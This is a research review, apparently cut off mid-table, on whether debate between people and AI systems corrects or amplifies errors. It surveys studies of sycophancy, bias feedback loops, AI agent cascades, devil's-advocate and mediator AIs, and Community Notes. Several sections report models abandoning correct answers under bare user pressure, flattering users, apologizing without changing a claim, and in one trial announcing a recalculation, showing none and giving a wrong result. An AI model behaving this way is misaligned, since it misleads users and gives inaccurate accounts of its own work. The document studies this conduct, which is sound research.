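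Someone who argues back against an AI will be harder to mislead than someone who only listens, but also harder to correct. Whether arguing back makes people's beliefs more accurate therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Tomaino's findings suggest that developers could make users more resistant to persuasion by telling them that the system can change its mind. That would be honest only if the system does change its position in response to good arguments.

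### The missing opponent

Nearly all of these experiments resemble a consultancy more than a debate, because one skilled adviser argues for an assigned side and the only person who could object is the one it is trying to persuade. In the conspiracy experiments, participants wrote about 120 words per conversation, while the AI wrote between 820 and 2,580, depending on the model. In the experiments with human judges, people abandoned right answers much more often after a consultancy than after a debate. The finding that AI persuades about as well for falsehood as for truth may therefore apply only to unopposed AI.

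In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues set Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 formal six-turn debates, each rated by five people. This design gives the AI a capable opponent, but it measures who argued better. To measure whether the true side has an advantage, researchers would also need to use questions with known answers and record what the audience believed before and after.

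Judged debates between two AI systems meet these requirements. Of these, the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues is the closest to the conspiracy experiments. Debate made people more accurate in that study, and consultancy didn't. But few of the participants held general views that led them to wrong answers, so the study doesn't show how two opposing advocates would affect a committed believer in a conspiracy theory.

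In the conspiracy experiments, participants heard one AI system argue for a theory and another rebut it. If people followed whoever spoke last, a correction after a true case should have weakened that case too. Costello and colleagues tested this with the four newer models by having GPT-4o review the arguments against a theory in the same way, and belief in the theory stayed down. That is encouraging for debate, but GPT-4o was told to correct only false claims, and an opponent told to win might have attacked the true ones as well.

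## Experiments on how AI systems respond to opposing arguments

In most experiments on persuasion, researchers assign the AI a fixed side, so only the person can change sides. But debate can correct errors on both sides only if the AI also changes its answer when given good reasons and keeps it when given bad ones.

### Two ways to fail

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a cook to boil kidney beans before putting them in a slow cooker. If the cook replies "I don't think that's right," the chatbot should keep its answer. But if the chatbot wrongly says that boiling is unnecessary, and the cook quotes official food-safety advice, it should change its answer.

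Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separately measured how well four small models resisted bare pressure and how well they corrected errors when given evidence. When a model was right, the researchers named a wrong answer and asked if it was sure, which gave a corruption rate. When a model was wrong, they showed it a note with relevant evidence, which gave a correction rate.

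| Model | Gave up right answers under pressure | Corrected wrong answers after a note | Corrected them when the user stated the note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The Llama models gave in to pressure unsupported by evidence more often than they responded to evidence. Qwen3 resisted pressure much better but still failed to respond to evidence nearly half the time.

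Training a model to keep its right answers under pressure can make it worse at correcting its wrong ones. After Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 to resist pressure on a set of fact-checking questions, it gave up right answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong ones about 50 points less often. Training for both abilities at once failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set. The researchers found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviors, which may be why the two are hard to separate.

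### Sycophancy and training on approval

Giving up a right answer because the user objects is a form of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the facts. (AI judges that conform to a majority do something similar with each other.)

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on human approval. Suppose a rater believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and prefers a reply that agrees to one that says Canberra. Training on that preference makes the model a little more likely to agree with people in general. This can happen even if raters are usually right, because agreeing with them earns approval when they are wrong too. *Not One Belief* (2026) notes that earlier research traced sycophancy partly to people's preference for agreement. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) recounts that OpenAI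 withdrew an update to GPT-4o that year because it was too flattering and agreeable.

*Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (Wang, Yue and Sun, 2023) suggests another way that training could cause models to give in to objections. When a model makes a mistake, trainers may reward it for admitting it and apologizing. But a model that couldn't solve the problem probably can't tell what was wrong with its answer, so it may learn only to apologize when someone objects.

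Newer evidence suggests that approval ratings aren't the main cause of sycophancy. Developers usually train a model to predict text, then to imitate example replies, and then on people's preferences between replies. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage. On three measures of sycophancy, the models' scores after the imitation stage were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It made two of the three models less likely to give up right answers.

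These models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a company that trains heavily on its users' ratings might see a larger effect. Approval could also influence a model earlier in training, since the people who select the example replies presumably choose ones they like.

### When a user disputes a right answer

Wang, Yue and Sun took problems that ChatGPT had solved correctly and had it argue with a second copy that played a user with a wrong solution. On school mathematics, ChatGPT ended up accepting a wrong answer in 24% of conversations. ChatGPT and the simulated user each opened one conversation per problem, and ChatGPT failed in at least one of the two on 42% of problems. On the other sets of questions, that figure ranged from 23% to 96%. Even when ChatGPT had solved a mathematics problem correctly in nine out of nine further attempts, it failed 35% of the time. In half of the 30 failures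 that Wang and colleagues examined, ChatGPT simply apologized and accepted the user's answer.

The experiment included only questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly, so a model that never changed its answers would have scored perfectly. The results show how often opposing arguments led ChatGPT to abandon a correct answer, but not how often such arguments would lead it to correct a wrong one.

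Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured both rates in eight models. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and used one model's answer to challenge the other's. The challenged model was correct in about half the cases, and the challenge was correct in the rest. In one version, the model saw both answers side by side and judged between them. In the others, it had already answered and the challenge came from a user.

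The last two columns of the table apply the average rates to a model that starts with 50% or 90% of its answers correct and faces a challenge to each one.

| Form of the challenge | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Accuracy after starting at 50% | Accuracy after starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 56% | 31% | 62% | 68% |
| User gives full reasoning | 66% | 45% | 61% | 56% |
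| User formally submits an answer without reasons | 32% | 16% | 58% | 78% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 65% | 43% | 61% | 58% |
| "The answer should be C." | 93% | 76% | 59% | 31% |

Every kind of challenge helps the model that is right half the time and harms the one that is right 90% of the time. Kim and Khashabi recommend side-by-side comparison because it has the largest gap between the two rates. Side-by-side comparison suits a model that is often wrong, but the formal answer without reasons does the least harm to a mostly accurate one. The calculation makes challenges look worse than they are in ordinary use, because people don't dispute every answer and probably dispute wrong ones more often.

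The models gave way most often to a flat assertion with no reasons. Argument quality still had some effect. When a user gave full reasoning, a separate AI judge rated the arguments that succeeded slightly better than the model's original reasoning, and those that failed somewhat worse. The models also differed widely. When given full reasoning for a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 gave way 24% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 80%.

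### Newer models

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in about 760,000 trials. Each model saw a question, its earlier answer and a one-line objection, then answered again. The researchers also ran a matched control without the objection, so they could subtract changes that would have happened anyway.

On moral questions, the ranking of models depended on how the user objected, which a single sycophancy score would not show. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned its answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Neither objection shifted Opus 5's verdicts.

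Six of the models also tracked numbers through a series of calculations with known answers. After a mild objection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. It did this by redoing the arithmetic. Under most kinds of polite objection, the share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to at least 70%, and 85% to 94% of those replies reached the correct conclusion. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers about 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones. In one trial, it had worked through 54 rounds correctly, but after the objection it announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a wrong result.

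In a smaller test, Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet's answer with a full worked solution that was either right or contained one error. Under two objections, Sonnet corrected the flawed solution 57% and 38% of the time, and abandoned the right one 6% and 4% of the time. Its correction rate was more than nine times its corruption rate, which would raise the accuracy even of a model that is already right 90% of the time. But under the same objections, Sonnet kept a wrong answer more often when it came with flawed working than when it was given alone.

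The user in these trials gave no evidence, but the objection helped because it prompted the model to check its answer. This may work only when the model has a way to check, such as redoing a sum. It can't work out a fact like a composer's birthplace by trying harder. For short factual answers, *Not One Belief* found that empty challenges made models abandon right answers but didn't lead them to correct wrong ones.

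Nine of the eleven models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, so they might check themselves more often in normal use, though that wouldn't guarantee a right answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that, in models with strong reasoning, the most common failure under pressure was that the written reasoning stayed correct but the final answer changed to a wrong one.

Users can also mistake an apology for a correction. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues challenged 14 models on questions of fact, explanation and advice (*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, 2026). The models apologized in 33% of replies, but 59% of the replies with an apology kept the original claim. The share of replies that dropped the claim altogether ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. About 96% of the first answers to the factual questions were right, so the study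 provides little evidence about how well models correct their errors.

### Open-mindedness without an agreed answer

On many disputed issues, nobody can tell whether a change of mind corrects an error. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested how far models shift their positions on such issues when they read arguments. Their benchmark, inspired by Mill's *On Liberty*, covers 107 American controversies from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website and includes about a thousand arguments written by people.

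The researchers asked each model to choose between two positions in neutral wording, first with no arguments and then with arguments that were one-sided, three to one, or evenly balanced. They asked each question in six wordings, 15 times per wording. Five models answered on all 107 issues, and four others answered on the ten issues that had most divided the first five.

The open-mindedness score runs from 0 to 100 and counts a shift only if the model's most common answer flips. On the full set, scores ranged from 5.2 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.1 for Claude Opus 4. On the ten most divisive issues, they ranged from 5.7 for Grok 3 mini to 10.6 for Grok 3. These low scores understate how much the models shifted, since arguments for a position a model already takes can't flip its answer.

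On some issues the shifts were large. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on taking down historic statues, but it favored removal in every trial after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97% of the time after reading only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always opposed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, when it read only arguments against the law. Adding one argument in favor reduced its opposition to 7%. Opus 4 often refused to take a position on gun control and other contentious subjects, but it stopped refusing when given any arguments to read.

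Triedman and Shmatikov don't say what score a model should have. They point out that the score also measures how easily someone could manipulate a model by controlling what it reads. It gives the most weight to flips after balanced arguments, and those flips might reflect either careful weighing or an unstable answer.

Even when a question has no agreed answer, researchers could test whether a model responds to the quality of arguments. They could give it a strong and a weak case for one position, then do the same for the opposite position. An open-minded model should shift its position more in response to the strong case both times. MillStone varies the number and balance of arguments but not their quality, so it can't distinguish this kind of open-mindedness from a tendency to follow whatever the model has just read.

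### Whether AI debaters have convictions

Mill wanted people to hear opposing views from advocates who believed them, though a model that changes its position so readily may not seem capable of conviction. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI system's own view affects how well it argues. They asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions several times in different words, kept the 145 that every model answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each other from both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

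All four models did better when defending their own view. The researchers compared the debaters using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a larger gap between two ratings means the higher-rated player should win more often. OpenAI's o3 scored 111, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13, GPT-4o scored −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −88. The 199-point gap between o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash implies o3 should win about 76% of their debates.

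The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may explain part of the advantage. Regardless of who was debating, it chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, which suggests it had its own views. Some questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, had fairly obvious answers. If Haiku shared the debaters' views on these, a model defending its own view was also defending Haiku's. A second AI judge, GPT-5-chat, compared the arguments each model had made for and against its own view, and rated the arguments against it as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The models' beliefs may therefore have helped them win without improving their arguments.

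The models also didn't hold these beliefs firmly. When Carro and colleagues let them choose a side, they often switched to the judge's side if they were told the judge disagreed with them, but rarely switched otherwise. Switching made sense because they were instructed to win, but Mill's sincere advocate would have tried to change the judge's mind. The results better support using AI as a skilled devil's advocate, which Mill would accept when no believer was available, because the models argued well for positions other than the ones they chose when nobody was pressing them. No human judges took part, so people might rate the arguments differently.

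### Whether corrections last

A language model's answers depend on its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and on the text it is given. A user's correction normally changes only the text in that conversation, so the next user may get the same error.

If a thousand people ask a chatbot a question it always gets wrong, and the fifty who know the right answer persuade it 90% of the time, 45 conversations end with the right answer and 955 with the wrong one. The chatbot then gives the next thousand people the same wrong answer at first. In the model of correction and corruption, each round begins where the last one ended, but a chatbot returns to its starting accuracy with every new user. This also limits the damage from bad arguments, because a user who persuades it to abandon a right answer doesn't change the answers other users get.

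Corrections can reach later conversations in several ways. Some chatbots save notes about a user and reread them later, though this normally helps only that user and can also preserve the user's mistakes. Developers can change the instructions a chatbot receives at the start of each conversation, or withdraw a faulty version, as OpenAI did. If a chatbot searches the web, it may find a page that someone has corrected. The MillStone results suggest that a single document can sometimes change a chatbot's answer, but a false document could do the same.

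To change the model itself, developers have to retrain it. They can add corrected text to the material it learns to predict, write better example replies, or reward replies that avoid the error. They could also use conversations in which users objected, but they would need to know which objections were right. If a model started with 90% of its answers right and changed them at the rates Kim and Khashabi measured for challenges with full reasoning, only 56% would be right at the end. Training on those final answers would teach it many new errors. In mathematics and programming, developers can use an external check to keep the correct changes and discard the rest. For a disputed claim about history, they usually have to rely on someone's judgment.

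## Experiments on mixed groups and repeated exchange

An AI system that learns from people's judgments also learns their mistakes, and it can pass those mistakes on to the next people who use it. A single debate can't show whether errors shrink or grow as this repeats. Researchers have begun to test this by letting people and AI systems influence each other over many rounds, mostly on simple tasks.

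### How a small bias grew

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built a feedback loop one stage at a time. Participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, so anyone who answered "more sad" over half the time was biased toward that answer.

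1. **People.** Fifty people judged 100 sets each and answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. **AI.** The researchers trained an image classifier on those 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" for 65% of 300 new sets.
3. **New people.** Another 50 people judged 150 sets alone and showed no overall bias. They then judged 300 more. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could change their own. Their first answers drifted from 51% "more sad" in the first 50 sets to 61% in the last 50.

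The drift appeared in answers people gave before they saw the AI's answer for that set, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying individual answers.

The AI exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. If answers were random but 53% of them were "sad", a classifier that chose "sad" at random 53% of the time would match about half of them, while one that always chose "sad" would match 53%. When Glickman and Sharot trained a classifier on random answers with this split, it labeled every set "sad". When they trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "sad", it kept the 3-point bias without enlarging it. Noise that would have averaged out in a large group can therefore make an AI more biased than the people it learned from.

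The classifier was also slightly more accurate than those people (66% against 63%). A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the bias.

To test whether people do the same to each other, the researchers replaced the AI with 50 people, who studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. The researchers also told some participants that the AI's answers came from a person, or that a person's answers came from an AI. Each row of the table describes 50 people in the final stage.

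| Real source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer when the source disagreed | "More sad" at the start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 51% to 61% |
| AI | Person | 17% | 51% to 55% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49% to 55% |
| People | Person | 11% | No significant change |

The label had the larger effect on whether people gave way immediately. Both the label and the AI's stronger bias contributed to the drift.

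Whether the bias in a loop like this keeps growing depends on how much each pass multiplies it. The first group leaned 3 points toward "more sad", the AI leaned 15, and the new group leaned 11 by the end, so one pass multiplied the bias by almost four. If every pass did the same, something would have to remove nearly three-quarters of the bias each time to stop it from growing. In the human-only chain, the final group leaned about 1.5 points, less than the first group.

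Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they tested only one round of the feedback loop. They didn't train a second AI on the answers of the more biased group, and they didn't determine how long the bias lasts. With more rounds, the multiplier would also have to fall eventually, because the share of "more sad" answers can't exceed 100%.

### What people learned from an accurate AI

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was heading right. After each estimate, they saw an algorithm's estimate. One algorithm was always correct, one was about 25 points too high on average, and one scattered around the correct answer with the same average error as the biased one.

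With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7. The noisy algorithm produced no detectable bias. The accurate and biased algorithms had larger effects in follow-up experiments in which 50 people spent five blocks with a single algorithm. The accurate one reduced errors by 3.6 points, and the biased one left estimates 5 points too high.

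The accurate algorithm showed people the correct answer after every attempt, which in effect gave them feedback on their results. But nobody told them which algorithm to trust, and Glickman and Sharot found that the biased one influenced them just as much. Participants wrongly thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

Commercial systems can have similar effects. When the researchers asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. After seeing these pictures, participants were more likely to pick a white man from six faces as the probable financial manager (38%, up from 32%). People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

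*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes hiring experiments in which people copied the racial preferences of a moderately biased AI almost exactly, and resisted only when its bias was extreme. If this is typical, people will catch large errors but accept small ones, which repeated exchanges with the AI can then enlarge.

### When AI systems follow each other

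Errors can also spread without any retraining if each AI system sees what earlier ones chose. In the cascade model, farmers who could see each other's seed choices soon stopped using their own evidence. Hashemi and colleagues tested whether language models do something similar when recommending songs.

They borrowed their method from Music Lab, an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. The researchers divided participants into separate "worlds" that each developed their own charts, and let them download any of 48 unfamiliar songs. A song that succeeds on its merits should do well in every world, whereas luck would produce different hits in different worlds.

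Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 worlds for each of 13 language models, with 168,480 AI agents in all. Each agent received a description of a person with particular musical tastes, saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend. In one world, agents chose independently. In eight, they saw how many recommendations each song already had. In the other eight, they saw the same counts with the most popular songs listed first.

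The table shows how well a song's eventual popularity correlated with the choices of the first 30 agents or people in that world and, separately, with the choices of those who decided independently. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no match.

| Who chose | Counts only: first 30 | Counts only: independent | Counts and ranking: first 30 | Counts and ranking: independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
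| People (Music Lab) | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

When Gemma agents saw ranked lists, the choices of the first 30 almost entirely determined what later agents chose, and those early choices bore little relation to what Gemma agents preferred when they chose alone. GPT-5's early choices also predicted the outcome, but this is less worrying because its independent choices predicted it nearly as well. Early choices predicted the outcome better than independent choices did for 12 of the 13 models when agents saw only counts, and for all 13 when they also saw a ranking.

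People recovered from a misleading start better than AI did. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds where participants could see download counts, the charts matched independent tastes more closely in the second half than in the first. The match improved in some AI worlds and worsened in others, and with ranked lists the average change was close to zero. The researchers suggest that a cascade corrects itself when individual preferences are strong compared with social influence, because later participants then keep adding their own evidence.

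None of the changes tested in the experiment reliably made the AI cascades correct themselves, but several reduced how much the agents' choices differed from independent ones. Removing the ranking reduced the difference in 12 of the 13 models, and letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced it in all 13. The difference was less than half as large for models that reasoned before answering as for those that didn't, and it was generally smaller for more capable models. Reducing the randomness of the models' answers didn't help.

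The comparison with people is only approximate. Music Lab's participants listened to and downloaded songs, while the AI agents read the lyrics of different songs and made recommendations. The best song is a matter of taste, so the experiment measured departures from independent judgment, not errors. Because the agents saw earlier choices only as numbers, the experiment can't show whether explaining their choices would have corrected a bad start or reinforced it.

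### Mixing people and AI systems

Each of those populations consisted of copies of a single model. People and AI systems tend to make different mistakes, so a mixed group might be less likely to get stuck on a shared error.

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) tested mixed groups with a guessing game that had a right answer. In each of ten rounds, one player made ten guesses at a hidden word, such as "compass". Each guess received a score for how close it was in meaning to the hidden word, and each new player saw the best guess from the round before. The researchers compared groups of people, groups of AI agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and groups in which each round went at random to a person or an AI. The 503 human participants weren't told that some guesses might come from an AI.

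Mixed groups had the highest scores on average and AI-only groups the lowest. Human-only groups caught up with the mixed groups in the last two rounds, so mixing mainly helped groups reach those scores sooner.

In AI-only groups, Gemini searched close to the previous best guess in 99% of rounds, even when that guess was poor. Only 37% of the words these groups tried were distinct, compared with 58% in mixed groups. People explored further when the previous guess was poor and stayed close when it was good. An AI that followed a person therefore often had a better starting point, and Gemini scored much higher in mixed groups than among copies of itself. People scored about the same whether or not some of their partners were AI.

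Combining two AI models raised scores about a third as much as combining people with Gemini did. Gemini averaged 65 points alone and GPT-5.1 averaged 64, while groups containing both models averaged 73 and groups of people and Gemini averaged 88. Mixed panels of AI judges also gained more from discussion than uniform ones, at least when they had seven members.

Variety was useful in this game because the score was an external check on each guess. A good guess was kept no matter who made it or how many others were searching elsewhere.

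Two other experiments on mixed networks had no score of this kind. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged participants in a five-by-five grid and had them pass stories to their neighbors. Every story began with a man named John who couldn't find his key. After 25 rounds, people were still writing about John and his cat, while GPT-4o was writing about dreams and the cosmos. The AI-only network's stories were the most varied at first but became more uniform, while the mixed network's stories became more varied and eventually surpassed the AI-only network's in diversity.

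Shiiku and colleagues later ran a larger version of the experiment, with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents, and reported it in *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* (2026). They found the same pattern, and people wrote more varied stories in mixed networks than in human-only ones. Combining GPT and Claude again gave part of the benefit. A story can't be right or wrong, so these results show only that mixing can preserve the variety of ideas needed to correct errors.

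Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used a similar grid for a factual dispute over whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. The grid started with a nearly even mix of statements from the two sides. In each of eight rounds, participants read their neighbors' statements, picked the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. The researchers scored each opinion −1, 0 or 1 and measured polarization as the variance of these scores, which is 1 for an even split between the two sides and 0 for complete agreement.

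Polarization ended at 0.45 in the network of people, 0.20 in the mixed network, and an average of 0.36 over 21 runs of an all-AI network using the model Grok. The researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each. The margin of error for the Grok runs implies that their final scores typically differed from the average by about 0.3. If the other networks vary as much, the gap between 0.45 and 0.20 could easily be due to chance.

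Lower polarization isn't necessarily progress either. In the mixed network, statements denying that red meat causes these diseases disappeared. The score would have fallen just as far if the statements affirming it had disappeared instead, regardless of which side was right. Participants also had instructions to look for what the group would accept, which encourages agreement. When Gaubert and colleagues asked Grok agents for their own opinions instead, polarization ended at 0.57.

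### An AI that objects

Groups that agree too easily could appoint someone to disagree. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 for this role in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. In their experiment, 350 people in 120 groups of two or three predicted whether criminal defendants would commit another crime within two years. Each person first predicted alone, then saw an AI model's prediction. The group then discussed the case, and the majority of its members' final predictions decided its answer.

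The researchers had deliberately trained the prediction model on incomplete data, leaving out Black defendants with relatively few previous crimes. Its predictions were correct for 37.5% of such defendants that the groups saw, and for 62.5% of the others. The groups therefore needed to work out when to trust the model.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5 played that role, opposing either the AI's prediction or the view that most members had started with. It either raised three objections at the start or replied throughout the discussion. Only the version that opposed the AI's prediction and replied throughout made groups significantly more accurate. The improvement was at most about 7 percentage points, and the evidence for it is weak (*p* = 0.047, with four versions tested). The improvement also came mainly from the kinds of cases the prediction model had trained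 on, not the kinds it was worst at.

Opposing the majority had no detectable effect on accuracy, though only 17 groups had the version that did so throughout the discussion. The target of the objection may matter because everyone in a group sees the same AI prediction. If that prediction is wrong, it can mislead the whole group, and an objection to the majority may not address the error.

Groups that argued with the most successful devil's advocate were the most accurate but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. Developers who chose among these systems by user satisfaction might discard the one that helped.

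Assigned dissent also differs from sincere dissent, a difference that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues studied in 2001. Chiang and colleagues summarize the research as showing that dissent is most powerful when the dissenter believes it, and that role-players find this hard to imitate. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) adds that playing the role can threaten a person's acceptance by the group. An AI can take on that social risk in a person's place, but its dissent is still assigned.

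Sincere dissent is also evidence that the majority is wrong. Suppose a majority is right 70% of the time, and a colleague objects to 60% of its mistakes and 20% of its correct decisions. When she objects, the chance that the majority is wrong rises from 30% to 56%, even before she gives a reason. A devil's advocate objects every time, so its objection leaves the chance at 30%, and only its arguments can help. Groups may reasonably take such an objector less seriously. None of these experiments compared an AI devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter on questions with known answers.

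### An AI that drafts a common position

A mediator, by contrast, tries to find something the whole group can accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. The researchers tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of about five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

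Members first write their opinions privately. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show. Members rank those drafts and privately criticize the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

In 75 groups, a randomly chosen member also wrote statements as a human mediator, earning a bonus for each one the group preferred. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were usually longer, but they still won more support after the researchers accounted for length.

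Members preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. To test whether they simply liked whatever came last, the researchers compared revisions by a system that had read the members' private criticisms with revisions by one that hadn't. Groups ranked the revisions informed by the criticisms higher.

Members' views also moved closer together after they used the mediator, but not after they only exchanged opinions. Support for the majority position grew, but Tessler and colleagues report that the revised statements gave prominent space to minority criticisms. Outside raters saw no significant difference between the AI and human statements in whether they included the minority's view.

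These results concern agreement rather than accuracy. The researchers' index is the share of members who agree with a position minus the share who disagree, so a group that is unanimously wrong gets the highest score. This suits a question like the voting age, where people have to settle on something and there is no answer to check. On a factual question, though, a group could score well by agreeing on a statement that hides a real problem. Suppose three engineers think a bridge is safe and two have seen a crack. All five might endorse a statement that the bridge is broadly safe but deserves regular inspection, which would get the highest score without making the crack any less dangerous.

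The mediator was trained on people's approval, so it could have the same weakness as a debater trained on verdicts. If all the members share a false belief, a statement that repeats it will probably score well. But a statement that mentions the crack gives the group a reason to inspect it. The experiments didn't test which effect is stronger. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that, despite much speculation about AI tools for deliberation, researchers have done relatively little to test whether they work.

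### Which features separated correction from amplification

Four features recur in the experiments that went well, but the evidence for them is uneven.

**Independent first answers** have the most direct support. In the song experiment, the same models choosing among the same songs produced stable results when agents chose alone and unpredictable results when they saw earlier choices. But answering first doesn't protect people from a bias they learn over time. In the face experiment, participants judged each set of faces before seeing the AI's answer and still absorbed its bias. Periods of working alone might help, since most of the initial bias in that task faded as people practiced without a partner.

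Using a mix of models helped in the word game and the stories, and adding people helped more. Nobody has yet tested whether mixing models stops a cascade like the ones in the song experiment.

**Feedback on results** made people more accurate in the dot experiment and let groups recognize good guesses in the word game. The feedback has to be correct, though, because people learned as readily from an algorithm that was consistently wrong. Every group in the word game received scores, so that experiment can't show how much the scores contributed.

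**Protection for minority views** has the weakest evidence of improving accuracy. Reading members' criticisms made the mediator's statements more acceptable, but arguing against the majority didn't detectably improve predictions about defendants. A better test would give the mediator factual questions in groups where only the minority starts out right, and count how often the whole group reaches the right answer.

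## Observations of open contestation outside the laboratory

Experiments on debate mostly last minutes or hours, and researchers choose the questions. On social media, people argue about claims they care about, decide whom to listen to, and may return to the same dispute for months. Field observations can show whether the effects found in experiments also occur under these conditions. But nobody assigns people at random to see a correction, so those who see one may differ from those who don't. Most disputed posts also have no agreed answer. Researchers therefore tend to measure whether people approved of a correction or whether professional fact-checkers agreed with it, though either group can endorse a false correction.

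### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts on X, has relied on volunteers since 2021. In September 2025 X began letting AI systems write notes too. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the process from inside the company:

1. Users request a note on a post, or reply to it with a question such as "is this true?" X passes these posts to AI writers.
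2. An AI writer looks for evidence and proposes a note. Outside developers can run their own writers, but each must first pass automated quality checks on 50 notes.
3. Volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A label tells them that an AI wrote it.
4. An algorithm uses the ratings to decide whether everyone should see the note.

The algorithm doesn't count votes. In its basic form, it models each rating as

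rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The Community Notes algorithm on X infers people's viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes, and these inferred viewpoints closely match their political leanings. X shows a note only if its helpfulness score is high enough, and that score leaves out any support that raters' viewpoints can explain.

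Suppose 80 of 100 raters lean left and 20 lean right. One note has the support of 90% of the left and 10% of the right, for 74 votes. A second has the support of 65% of each side, for 65 votes. A majority vote would pass both and rank the partisan note higher. But halfway between the two camps, the partisan note has only 50% support and the second note still has 65%, so the algorithm ranks the second note higher even though it has fewer votes.

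This rule keeps a large faction from imposing its errors, but it can't catch an error that both sides share. It also blocks true notes that one side rejects. X accepts a low correction rate in exchange for a low corruption rate. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites findings that 91% of posts with a proposed note never display one, and that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. This is partly because there are too few raters. According to Miller and colleagues, 54% of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for display.

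### How AI-written notes compare

Two studies have conflicting results on whether AI-written notes are more likely to appear than human-written ones. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, compared all the AI and human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with the notes people wrote on the same posts.

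| Study | Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purnell | Shown to everyone | 18.0% | 8.9% |
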